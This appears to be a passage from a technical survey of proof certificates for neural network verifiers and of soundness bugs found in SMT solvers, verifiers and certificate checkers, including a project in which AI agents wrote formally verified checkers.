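2. At each split, it confirms that the branches are exactly the on and off cases of a ReLU constraint in the query. On entering a branch, it adds that branch's equations and bounds to its current list.
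3. For each lemma, it uses the vector to recalculate the starting bound, confirms that the rule allows the conclusion, and adds the new bound.
4. At each leaf, it combines the equations as the vector prescribes and confirms that the maximum is negative. If the leaf only names a variable, it confirms that this variable's bounds contradict each other.

The second step fails if a branch is missing, and the third or fourth step should fail if a vector is wrong. The checker doesn't pivot, search or choose where to split. It also never divides, which makes it less vulnerable to rounding errors than the solver.

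A leaf's constraints may be contradictory even if its vector fails to prove it, so Isac and colleagues let the checker pass the constraints of a rejected leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver that uses exact arithmetic. They suggest that a proof from cvc5 could replace the faulty vector in the tree.

### The first test

Isac and colleagues tested the method on the 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu, with four properties for each. Marabou reported 113 of the 180 queries as unsatisfiable. The certificates for those 113 had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 each on average.

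The checker rejected 77 leaves, roughly one in 19,000, and fully accepted the certificates for 97 of the 113 queries. Most of the other 16 had only a few faulty leaves, but one had many. Isac and colleagues suspect that this query is inherently numerically difficult, for instance because some of its coefficients are very small. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues reran the benchmark and again found a single query whose certificate either failed the check or used up the available memory.

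cvc5 showed that all 77 rejected leaves were unsatisfiable, taking less than 20 seconds for each query it received. So Marabou's verdicts were right even where its certificates were wrong, although for those 16 queries this conclusion relies on cvc5. The result also suggests a useful division of labour. SMT solvers are far too slow for whole networks, but after Marabou's splits and deductions, they can handle the few cases where its arithmetic isn't precise enough.

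Producing the certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. Checking them was faster than solving, by 66.5% on average. Both results are encouraging, especially since cvc5 becomes several times slower when it writes some of its proof formats. However, some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds did not yet support proofs, so Isac and colleagues turned them off for the experiments. The 5.7% doesn't include any slowdown from turning them off.

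### Gaps in the certificates

The certificates also don't cover preprocessing. Before the search, Marabou simplifies the query by tightening bounds, merging variables it finds to be equal and removing variables with only one possible value. The 2022 version started recording its proof after this step, so a certificate proved only that the simplified query had no solution. If a bug in preprocessing had lowered the upper bound of x₁ from 3 to 2.5, for example, the certificate would prove nothing about inputs with x₁ between 2.5 and 3, and the checker would still accept it. The eDRAT certificates for SMT solvers don't cover preprocessing either.

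The method also works only for functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, and not for curved ones such as the sigmoid. In 2024, according to Wu and colleagues, Marabou could still produce certificates with only some of its features, and not when it solved a query in parallel.

The checker was an ordinary C++ program without a correctness proof. Isac and colleagues proposed trusting it because it is much simpler than the verifier. But it used floating-point arithmetic, so its sums could be slightly wrong. For example, in the usual double-precision format, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 comes out as about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. If a checker only tests whether the maximum is negative, an error of this size can make it accept a leaf that does have a solution. The toy example's −2 is safely below 0, but a sum over hundreds of variables may be much closer to 0. The 77 rejected leaves show that the checker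 caught some faulty vectors, but not whether it accepted others.

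## How exact, how large and how widely available are neural network certificates?

Marabou's first certificate checker used floating-point arithmetic and had not been proved correct. Researchers have since built a checker that uses exact arithmetic and is proved correct, made the certificates much smaller and translated them into a standard format. But the fastest neural network verifiers work differently from Marabou, and most verifiers still produce no certificates.

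### An exact, verified checker

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a new checker for Marabou's certificates, written in Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant. The checker and the theorem about it are both written in Imandra, so nobody has to translate a verified algorithm into a separate program. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers of any length, so the check has no rounding errors.

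One of their examples is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two neurons and the output y = 2f₂ − f₁. The query asks for an output between 4 and 5. On the branch where the second neuron is off, the leaf needs only these constraints:

- Equation: 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0
- Bounds: −f₂ ≥ 0, f₁ ≥ 0, y − 4 ≥ 0

The leaf's vector selects the equation. The checker then adds whatever multiples of the bounds make the variables cancel:

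(2f₂ − f₁ − y) + 2(−f₂) + f₁ + (y − 4) = −4

In a solution, the first bracket would be 0 and the other terms would be at least 0, so the sum couldn't be −4.

Marabou still calculates the vector in floating-point arithmetic, but rounding errors can't make the exact check accept a false claim. The checker takes the numbers in the vector as they are and calculates the multiples of the bounds itself, so the variables always cancel completely. A rounding error in the vector only changes the constant that remains, and the checker rejects the leaf if that constant is no longer negative.

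The soundness theorem states that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the query has no solution. The proof is by induction on the tree. For leaves, it uses the easy half of Farkas' lemma, which took nearly 200 lines to prove in Imandra. For splits, whether on a neuron or on a single variable (such as x ≤ 3 or x ≥ 3), it shows that any solution of the query satisfies the bounds on at least one of the two branches. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues presented an earlier version in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), with proofs for the leaves and some facts about splits, but not for the whole algorithm.

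The theorem doesn't cover the lemmas that Marabou derives from ReLU constraints. The checker has code to handle these lemmas, but its developers have not yet proved that code sound. This is a serious restriction, because Desmartin and colleagues consider lemmas key to handling larger queries. The theorem also starts from a list of equations, bounds and ReLU constraints, and doesn't establish that this list describes the original network correctly.

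For the tests, the researchers switched off certificates for these lemmas and chose queries that Marabou could solve quickly. One set of queries concerned a network with 137 ReLU neurons that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The other concerned a robot controller with 32 ReLU neurons. The researchers checked only the certificates smaller than 5 MB, which were 276 of 293 for the first network and 180 of 213 for the second. The C++ and Imandra checkers both accepted all of them.

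| Average time per query | Collision prediction | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, solving | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The Imandra checker took about 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as solving and C++ checking together. Compared with the C++ checker alone, it was roughly 900 times slower on the robot controller and 8,000 times slower on collision prediction. Exact arithmetic probably explains only part of the slowdown. The Imandra program stores vectors as plain lists, zeros included, and Desmartin and colleagues expect better data structures to make it much faster. A correctness proof needn't make a checker slow, as the speed of lrat_isa showed for SAT.

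### Discarding unnecessary lemmas

Marabou's certificates contain many lemmas that the final contradiction doesn't need. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac and colleagues remove these while Marabou is still running.

They explain the method with a small network whose output is y = f₂ + 2f₃. The query asks for y ≤ −1, which is impossible because neither f₂ nor f₃ can be negative. Suppose Marabou learns two lemmas, f₂ ≤ 0 and b₃ ≤ 0, before it finds a contradiction. The final vector then combines the equations into

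−f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y = 0.

The checker finds the maximum of the left side from the upper bounds of b₃ and y (0 and −1) and the lower bounds of f₁, f₂ and f₃ (all 0). The maximum is −2, so the equation can't hold.

This calculation uses the lemma b₃ ≤ 0 but not the lemma f₂ ≤ 0, because f₂ has a negative coefficient and only its lower bound matters. The program then takes the vector that proves b₃ ≤ 0 and traces its bounds in the same way. That vector doesn't use f₂ ≤ 0 either, so the certificate can leave this lemma out.

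A further step can remove more lemmas because the maximum is often well below zero. Before Marabou learned the lemma b₃ ≤ 0, the upper bound of b₃ was 1. With this weaker bound the maximum is −1, which is still negative, so the certificate doesn't need that lemma either. In general, the program calculates how much the maximum would rise without each lemma. It drops the lemmas with the smallest effect first and stops before the contradiction would fail.

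Isac and colleagues prove that this leaves the fewest possible lemmas for each vector. It doesn't always give the smallest certificate overall, because several vectors may share a lemma. They therefore tried a variant that first drops the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas. The table shows that variant's average results, measuring size by the number of vectors for leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | ReLU neurons | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking time | Solving time |
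|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 53,145 | −88% | +8% |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 65 to 198 | 163,592 | 51,493 | −80% | +20% |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 11,550 | −78% | +10% |
| MaxLeaky (types of wine) | 64, plus 48 neurons of other kinds | 55,343 | 34,847 | −29% | −1% |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,027 | −66% | +7% |
| SafeNLP (text) | 128 | 55,067 | 10,063 | −84% | +8% |

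Certificates shrank by 37% to 82%, while solving became 7% to 20% slower on every benchmark except MaxLeaky. Tracing dependencies accounted for most of the reduction, and exploiting the slack in each contradiction contributed less.

The method also lets Marabou solve queries that it couldn't before. When Marabou finishes a branch of the tree, it deletes that branch's unused lemmas, which saves memory. With 16 GB of memory and a five-hour limit, the old version found 82 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries unsatisfiable and ran out of memory on 57. With dependency tracing alone, Marabou found 107 unsatisfiable and never ran out of memory. The variant in the table, which produced the smallest certificates, found only 96.

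Before minimisation, an average CORA query took 1,278 seconds to solve and another 1,633 seconds to check. Minimisation reduced the checking time to 365 seconds. In the first ACAS Xu experiments, checking had taken far less time than solving, but this doesn't hold for every network.

All these measurements use Marabou's C++ checker. Minimisation removes only unnecessary lemmas, so the certificates still rely on the rest, which the Imandra theorem doesn't cover. The 1,750-neuron results therefore lack the exact, verified check that the 137-neuron results have.

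### Using proofs to speed up the search

A SAT solver learns a clause from each conflict so that it doesn't repeat the mistake elsewhere. A neural network verifier can do the same if it can identify which of its splits caused a contradiction, and the certificate contains this information.

Suppose a verifier has set neurons 1, 2 and 3 to "on" and reaches a contradiction. It traces the bounds in the proof back through the lemmas until it reaches bounds from the query or from a split. If the only splits it finds are on neurons 1 and 3, it learns the clause "neuron 1 is off or neuron 3 is off". It can then skip every case in which both are on, whatever the state of neuron 2. Without minimisation, unnecessary lemmas might have brought neuron 2 into the clause and made it less useful.

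Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, built a verifier that works this way. The SAT solver CaDiCaL chooses the splits and manages the learned clauses, while Marabou handles the arithmetic. Some earlier verifiers also learned clauses, but they could need repeated calls to a linear programming solver to find them. PICID takes its clauses from proofs Marabou has already produced, so each clause comes with a justification.

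PICID writes its certificates in Alethe, the SMT proof format that Carcara checks. The certificate combines Marabou's proofs of the learned clauses with CaDiCaL's LRAT proof that these clauses contradict each other. Alethe needs no special rule for neurons. For example, an existing rule derives the clause "the neuron is on or f = 0" from the ReLU constraint "if the neuron is on, then f = b, otherwise f = 0".

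Carcara isn't verified, but it uses exact arithmetic and has much less code than PICID. Isabelle can also reconstruct Alethe proofs. In the experiments, more than 99% of PICID's certificates passed the check. The one wrong verdict was noticed because its proof identified the steps that could have caused it. PICID can split a query among parallel workers and combine their proofs, whereas Marabou previously could not write certificates when it ran in parallel.

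PICID was significantly faster than another neural network verifier and an SMT solver that both write Alethe proofs. This comparison doesn't show how PICID performs against verifiers that write no proofs. PICID currently supports only ReLU networks, and its certificates, like Marabou's, don't cover preprocessing.

### How the fastest verifiers prove a bound

The fastest verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, spend most of their time propagating bounds through the network. They start with the permitted inputs and calculate bounds for each layer in turn. These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors can do for many cases at once.

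For example, the toy network from the first section has one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The property to prove is that y is at most 1. The simplest method gives each neuron a fixed range. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so this method proves only that y is at most 2, which is too weak.

CROWN bounds each neuron by straight lines instead. If a neuron's input s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

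ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

The right side is the line that meets ReLU at both ends of the range. With l = −1 and u = 1, the two neurons satisfy

- ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2
- ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2

Adding these gives y ≤ 1, because the terms with x cancel. This proves the property without any splits.

Lines can also bound the neuron's output from below. For any number α from 0 to 1, ReLU(s) is at least αs, and the verifier can adjust α for each neuron to get the best final bound. If that bound still isn't good enough, the verifier splits on neurons and tries again.

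None of this produces a Marabou certificate directly, because Marabou gets its vectors from the equations in the simplex algorithm, which bound propagation doesn't use. Its ReLU lemmas also state only fixed bounds such as f ≤ 5, not lines such as f ≤ (x + 1)/2. Isac and colleagues leave proofs for these lines to future work. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in the meantime, verifiers switch off the optimisations that their proofs can't cover, which makes them slower.

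### What a bound certificate would contain

The final step in the example is easy to certify. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, calls this kind of proof an entailment certificate. Suppose the known inequalities have the form Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables, and the goal is to show that cᵀv ≤ τ. The certificate is a vector λ with no negative entries for which

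λᵀA = cᵀ and λᵀb ≤ τ.

In the toy network, the outputs of the two neurons, h₁ and h₂, satisfy the known inequalities h₁ − x/2 ≤ 1/2 and h₂ + x/2 ≤ 1/2. Multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. A checker can confirm this sum exactly if the multipliers are fractions.

The checker also has to confirm each line, which is valid only if l and u are correct. For example, if x could be as low as −2, the line (x + 1)/2 would give −0.5 there, although ReLU is never negative. So the certificate must justify the range of every neuron that needs a line. In a deep network, these ranges depend on lines in earlier layers, which depend on other ranges, and so on back to the input.

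A certificate can include all of these steps, or it can record only the verifier's choices and leave the checker to repeat the propagation. The second kind is smaller, but the checker has to do the same matrix calculations as the verifier, preferably in exact arithmetic or with all rounding in the safe direction.

### TorchLean

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is a working system that takes this second approach. It is a library for defining, training and verifying neural networks in the proof assistant Lean. It turns a network into a graph of basic operations, each with a precise mathematical definition, and checks certificates against this graph.

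A certificate from an α,β-CROWN-style solver contains:

- a range for each neuron's input
- the upper and lower lines for each node in the graph
- the value of α for each neuron that could be on or off
- for a case created by splitting, which neurons are on and which are off

TorchLean recalculates the bounds and rejects the certificate if they don't match, so the solver can run on a graphics processor without anyone having to trust it.

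George and colleagues tested bound propagation on 30 queries about classifiers of handwritten digits.

| Method | Queries proved safe | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges, in Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lines, in Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lines with adjusted α, in Lean | 6 | 14.21 s |
| External solver, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.39 s |
| External solver, graphics processor | 13 | 7.67 s |

The external solver proved 13 queries safe, compared with six for Lean, but its results count as checked only once Lean has replayed its certificates. At least seven of the 13 therefore had no Lean check in this test. Lean checked its six using ordinary floating-point numbers, which its kernel can't reason about, so those results also depend on Lean's compiled code being correct and on rounding errors being harmless.

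TorchLean also has a precise model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, but it is slow. In one experiment, one training step for a controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with this model. Checking can be fast for simple networks. For a digit classifier with a single linear layer and no ReLU neurons, TorchLean certified that small changes to the image would not alter the answer for 318 of 360 test images. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average.

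TorchLean can also define and run much larger kinds of model, including the transformers used for language, but this doesn't mean it can certify useful properties of them.

### Proposals

Another way to certify large networks is to prove the property for a smaller one. Elboher and colleagues propose a two-part certificate. One part proves that the smaller network is safe, and the other proves that the original is safe if the smaller one is.

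CORA, a tool that merges neurons with similar ranges, produces the smaller network. In one example, two neurons always output 0 and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. The next layer multiplies their outputs by 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. CORA can replace all three with an unknown constant in this range. If the smaller network is safe for every value of the constant, the original is safe too, because its three neurons always contribute a value in that range.

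Marabou can already handle such a constant as an additional input, so it could produce the first part of the certificate. For the second part, the checker would recalculate the ranges and confirm each merge, but it wouldn't have to decide which neurons to merge. The smaller network may violate the property even when the original doesn't, and then CORA has to undo some merges and try again. Any verifier could do these trial runs, and Marabou would only have to write a proof at the end.

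This would let certificates benefit from one of the main methods for handling large networks. But Elboher and colleagues describe it as work in progress that they have yet to implement and test. It's unclear how much smaller the certificates would be, since merging too many neurons makes the ranges too wide to prove anything.

Gokavarapu's rational certificates are also a proposal. They would let a solver use floating-point arithmetic internally as long as it exported its multipliers as fractions. Gokavarapu proves that a contradiction between linear inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 multipliers. This limits the size of each leaf's proof but not the number of leaves.

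A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), describes a verifier that would combine these certificates with splits and learned clauses. The verifier would also merge results from different branches. For example, if y is at most 3 on one branch and at most 5 on the other, then y is at most 5 on both, and the verifier could reuse this bound elsewhere. The paper outlines how to test such a verifier but reports no results. The individual checks are simple and sound, but it is not yet known whether a fast verifier could export all the necessary numbers without slowing down too much.

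### Competitions and the largest networks

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, doesn't appear to require certificates for "unsatisfiable" answers. NeuralSAT entered every regular-track benchmark in both 2025 and 2026. The descriptions of it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) cover its methods, hardware and licences but mention no proof output. The same is true of nnenum, another entrant. According to Isac and colleagues, only a few verifiers can produce proofs, so a strict requirement like the SAT Competition's would exclude most tools.

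NeuralSAT might be easier to adapt than most. Like PICID, it combines clause learning with a separate solver for the arithmetic, so its certificates could have a similar structure. But its arithmetic solver relies on bound propagation and the commercial linear programming solver Gurobi. Each learned clause would need a justification from one of these.

The largest network in the minimisation experiments had 1,750 ReLU neurons. Isac and colleagues included every VNN-COMP benchmark that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle, so that size is close to its practical limit. Verifiers that don't produce certificates attempt far larger networks. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists NeuralSAT as an entrant on a benchmark named after VGG-16, an image classifier whose standard form has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons.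 That is more than 7,000 times as many, although entering a benchmark doesn't mean solving its queries.

The difference in difficulty is also smaller than the difference in the number of neurons. If a query allows only small changes to an image, bounds may settle most neurons without a split. But Marabou's method of writing proofs would still be hard to use on a network of this size. It keeps two vectors for every variable, and each vector has one number per equation. VGG-16 would have at least two variables and one equation per neuron, so storing every entry would take about six petabytes before the first split.

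## How often have solvers, verifiers and checkers been wrong?

Anyone who accepts an "unsatisfiable" answer without a certificate trusts that no bug in the solver affected it. Nobody knows how often solvers are wrong in everyday use, because a wrong "unsatisfiable" looks like a correct one. But researchers who searched for mistakes have found hundreds of wrong answers from SMT solvers, as well as mistakes in neural network verifiers and even in programs that check certificates.

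### Fuzzing SMT solvers

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Crashes are easy to notice, but the tester needs to know the right answer to recognise a wrong one.

Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, tested solvers by combining two formulas whose answers they already knew, so they also knew the answer to the combination. In one test, the first formula required x to be −1 and the second required y to be −1. Their tool, YinYang, introduced a new variable z to stand for x · y, then replaced some occurrences of x with z / y and some occurrences of y with z / x. The values x = −1, y = −1 and z = 1 satisfy the combined formula, but the solver CVC4 wrongly answered "unsatisfiable".

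YinYang can also combine two unsatisfiable formulas into one that must be unsatisfiable. It tested z3 and CVC4 on around 800 million formulas over four months in 2019. The solvers' developers confirmed 45 bugs, of which 29 caused wrong answers, 24 in z3 and five in CVC4. Eight of the 24 had been in z3 for three years.

The same researchers used a simpler method in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020). Their second tool, OpFuzz, has only 212 lines of code. It takes an existing formula, swaps an operator for another of the same type, such as "equals" for "greater than", and compares the answers of z3 and CVC4. One of the resulting formulas was

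2a/a = a/a = 1.

This formula has a solution, because SMT-LIB lets a division by zero have any value. If 0/0 is 1, then a = 0 is a solution. There are no others, because 2a/a is 2 for every other a. z3 wrongly answered "unsatisfiable".

In one year, developers confirmed 819 bugs that OpFuzz had found, including 157 wrong answers from z3 and 27 from CVC4. About two thirds of z3's wrong answers came from formulas about text strings or products of variables. Common kinds of formula also triggered wrong answers, with 14 from purely linear arithmetic and ten from bit-vectors.

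Comparing two solvers' answers can't reveal a mistake that both make. For example, YinYang found an unsatisfiable formula about strings that z3 and CVC4 both reported as satisfiable.

Winterer (2024), in *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers*, counts 1,825 bugs from five years of such testing. They include 483 wrong answers, 395 from z3 and 88 from CVC4 and its successor cvc5. Of the wrong answers, 286 occurred with the solvers' default settings.

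These totals include wrong "satisfiable" answers, which users can often catch by checking the solution. They also aren't error rates, because fuzzers are designed to produce strange formulas. The researchers very rarely found a bug when they ran z3 and CVC4 on the benchmark formulas before OpFuzz had changed them.

The solvers seem to be improving. Winterer also ran different versions of them on large sets of small formulas, and the results suggest that recent versions are more correct. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) used a language model to write programs that generate test formulas, based on the documentation of z3 and cvc5. These included formulas for new features that earlier fuzzers couldn't test. When one solver answered "satisfiable" and the other disagreed, the researchers checked the first solver's solution against the formula. If it held, the other solver was wrong. About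 ten million formulas led to 45 bug reports, only four of them about wrong answers. Three of the z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

Fuzzers are also becoming easier to apply to other programs. Maltsis and Winterer (2026), in *Typed Template Fuzzing*, used a language model to mark up sample inputs once, before testing, so the fuzzer needed no special knowledge of each input language. In six months they reported 135 bugs in 27 programs, including z3 and cvc5.

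Commercial tools have been wrong too. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the fuzzer Equifuzz found several soundness bugs in major commercial equivalence checkers, which check whether a hardware design behaves the same as a C program. Companies rely on these tools when they approve a design. The vendors have since fixed the bugs.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

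Often one neural network verifier declares a network safe and the others run out of time, which leaves no second answer to check the first against. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, as safe. No participant found a counterexample, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it used.

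In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) train networks that contain known counterexamples. They choose an input, its correct class and how far the input may change. They then pick a second input inside the permitted region, near its edge, and train the network to misclassify it. Any verifier that declares the region safe is therefore wrong.

The counterexample also has to be hard to find. Verifiers often begin with an adversarial attack, a quick search that adjusts the input step by step to make the network fail. If the attack succeeds, the verifier reports the counterexample and never starts the actual verification. So the training has two goals:

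- The network should get the planted input wrong, but only just. Training stops pushing once the wrong class's score is 0.01 ahead.
- The network should classify all other inputs in the region correctly. In each round, an attack looks for inputs that the network gets wrong, and training corrects them.

These goals conflict, and correcting the network on one input can break it on others. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on the inputs that the attack found in the last 300 rounds. When they tested training on only the inputs from the latest round, they got no hidden counterexamples.

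The benchmark contains 206 counterexamples hidden in 26 small networks. Ten were planted in each network, and those that strong attacks could find were removed. In the two networks examined more closely, an average change of less than 0.001 was enough to turn a counterexample into an input that the network gets right. The benchmark also includes 260 ordinary queries, so that developers can't assume every network is unsafe.

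Three verifiers declared some of the unsafe queries safe. Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with two methods of splitting a query, on neurons and on ranges of inputs.

| Verifier | Where it was wrong | False "safe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Two networks with average pooling | 10 of 10 splitting on neurons, 7 of 10 splitting on inputs |
| NeuralSAT | The same two networks | 10 of 10 splitting on neurons, 4 of 10 splitting on inputs |
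| Marabou 2023 | One network with tanh neurons, two vision transformers | 29 of 30 |
| Marabou 2024 | Nowhere, but it can't handle the transformers | 0 |
| PyRAT | Nowhere, but it can't handle the transformers | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were wrong for the same reason. An average pooling layer replaces each small block of values with its average. Both verifiers use a library called auto_LiRPA to calculate bounds, and it assumed that each block starts exactly where the previous one ends. This wasn't true of the test networks, so auto_LiRPA calculated wrong bounds without any warning. Anyone comparing the two verifiers would have seen them agree on many of these false verdicts. The library's developers have fixed the bug, and both verifiers now use the corrected version.

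The cause of Marabou's mistakes is still unknown, but its developers suspect the way it works with part of the commercial solver Gurobi. Marabou's certificates don't cover curved functions, so they could not have exposed the mistakes on the tanh network.

None of the verifiers made a false claim about the 16 networks that used only ReLU neurons and no average pooling or transformer layers. But the benchmark can miss serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues planted bugs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of these networks. One bug made the ranges of inputs and neurons too narrow, and the benchmark exposed it only once the ranges had shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. Another bug skipped cases at random, and the benchmark exposed it only when it skipped at least 38% of them.

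### Verified checkers written by AI agents

A benchmark can reveal that a verifier has a bug, but it can't confirm any particular answer. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, tried to certify every solver answer in a whole verification project. AI agents, most running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the checkers and proofs, about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which define what each checker's verdict means. Nobody reviewed the code or the proofs, and Philipp relied on Isabelle and Verus to reject faulty proofs.

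Most certificate formats have two checkers, but queries about bit-vectors and floating-point numbers have only one, written in Isabelle. For each format, the agents first wrote a specification, a checker and a soundness proof in Isabelle, whose code generator turned the checker into a program. For most formats, other agents then wrote a faster checker in Rust and used Verus to prove it correct against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. The two checkers have separate code and proofs and use different compilers, so a single bug is unlikely to affect both. However, nobody has proved that the copied specification matches the original.

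Verus relies on z3, so the proofs about the Rust checkers would depend on the kind of solver that Philipp wanted to avoid trusting. So the agents extended z3 to write certificates and checked every answer that Verus used in these proofs. For each query, another program checked the last step of Verus's translation into z3's input language.

A z3 certificate is a list of clauses, each with a justification:

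- Boolean steps are RUP steps with hints, as in LRAT.
- Theory steps contain the details needed to check them, such as Farkas multipliers for linear arithmetic or the value used in a quantifier instance.
- For a rewriting step, the checker converts both expressions to a standard form and compares them, so z3 doesn't have to list the rules it applied.
- Other steps define new symbols.

If z3 can't justify a step, it writes a hole in the proof. Unlike a hole in a cvc5 proof, this hole always fails when checked, but the checker only checks the steps it reaches by tracing the hints back from the empty clause. A hole therefore matters only if the contradiction depends on it.

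The project also covers answer-set programming, where a solver looks for sets of statements that follow from given rules without supporting each other in a circle. For example, the rules "a if b" and "b if a" don't make a and b true, because neither has any other support. The agents extended the solver clingo to write certificates when it reports that no answer set exists or that the one it found is optimal. These certificates include a step for ruling out circular support. Writing them made clingo about 16% slower.

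### Coverage and speed

The table shows how many results the checkers accepted.

| Results | Accepted |
|---|---|
| z3 queries from 20 Rust packages | 3,726 of 3,726 |
| A separate set of bit-vector queries | 80 of 81 (the last one is satisfiable) |
| SAT proofs of up to 4.6 GB | 206 of 206 |
| Answer-set proofs from clingo | 15,662 of 15,693 |

Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of the z3 queries, and the bit-vector checker accepted the other 16. Both answer-set checkers accepted the same 15,662 proofs. In another 322 runs, clingo wrote no proof because the proof format didn't support the chosen options.

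Checking all 3,726 queries took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 seconds for Verus's own work, but the ratio varied between packages. For the package that contains the Rust answer-set checker, Verus took 75 seconds and the checks took 545. For the one that contains the SMT checker, Verus took 1,291 seconds and the checks took 743.

The Rust checker for LRAT proofs was as fast as lrat-trim, the fastest unverified checker, when both used one processor thread. With eight threads, it took 38% of lrat-trim's time. It can use several threads because a RUP step depends only on the clauses in its hints. One thread can check step 1,000 while another checks step 10, and the proof is valid if every step passes. If the proof contains a RAT step, the checker switches to checking in order when it reaches that step.

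It was also about eight times faster than cake_lpr but, unlike cake_lpr, it relies on an unverified compiler. Philipp didn't compare it with lrat_isa. All the measurements come from a laptop that was also doing other work, so small differences aren't reliable.

### False certificates that checkers accepted

The agents also tested existing checkers and solvers, comparing them with their own checkers, with cvc5, and with a search through every possible answer. They found three checkers that accept false certificates. One is drat-trim, which accepted a proof that this formula is unsatisfiable:

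```
p cnf 10 2
8 0
-010 0
```

The first line declares ten variables and two clauses. The clauses require variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, so the formula has a solution. But drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero as octal, where 010 means eight. It therefore reads the last line as "not variable 8", which contradicts the clause above it. The false certificate is a single line, `0`, which adds the empty clause.

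Few programs write numbers with leading zeros, so this is unlikely to happen by accident. A mistake in lrat-check, a checker distributed with drat-trim, is more worrying because ordinary formulas can trigger it. The checker accepts the empty clause even when the hints don't lead to a conflict or when there are no hints. For example, it accepts such a proof for the clauses "x or y" and "not x or y", although setting y to true satisfies both. The agents found 229 cases of this kind.

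The third checker, lrat-trim, mishandles clauses such as "x or not x", which are always true. It accepts such a clause as a reason for x to be true, so it finds a contradiction if the formula also contains the clause "not x".

None of these three checkers has a soundness proof. Their mistakes matter most where their verdict is final, as drat-trim's is in Valido.

Several solvers gave wrong "unsatisfiable" answers:

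- With its default settings, z3 said that no set B could satisfy three conditions: B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}, it contains 0, and the union of B with itself has four elements. The whole set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies all three. With certain other settings, z3 also gave wrong answers about integer division.
- Boolector and Bitwuzla, two solvers for bit-vectors, misread definitions made at the same time. In "let a be 5 and b be a", the SMT-LIB standard says that b takes the value that a had before. Both solvers could make b equal to 5 instead.
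- clasp, the solver inside clingo, found no answer set for a program that has two. In another case it reported a solution as optimal although a better one existed. Programs written in clingo's normal input language don't trigger this bug.

z3 gave wrong answers about integer division, and the agents' checkers did not certify them. Sundance, a new SMT solver, produced a valid proof for a different problem from the one it was given.

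Philipp reported most of the bugs to the developers on 18 November 2026. Three days later, some were already fixed:

| Program | Status on 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| drat-trim | No reply yet |
| lrat-check | Already known, with a proposed fix |
| lrat-trim | Confirmed in the latest release, but the development version rejects the false proof |
| z3 | All three reports closed, two with a fix |
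| clasp | Both reports fixed |
| Sundance | Fix planned |
| Bitwuzla | Already fixed in version 0.10.0 |
| Boolector | Not reported, because the project has ended |

### What the agents' own tests missed

Philipp also tried to get false certificates past the agents' LRAT checker. It rejected every one, including an empty certificate and one that added the empty clause without hints. In a larger test, the Isabelle and Rust LRAT checkers agreed on all 14,555 cases. About 3,200 of these were certificates that they had to reject, and neither accepted any.

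The parts without a soundness proof were less reliable. To check Verus's translation, the agents had to define the exact meaning of the language that Verus uses just before it writes queries for z3. This definition failed four of its six independent reviews, although the agents' own checks had passed completely every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer got the system to certify a false claim by using a symbol that two of the system's programs read differently. The agents fixed this and found no other difference when they compared how the two programs read millions of test inputs.

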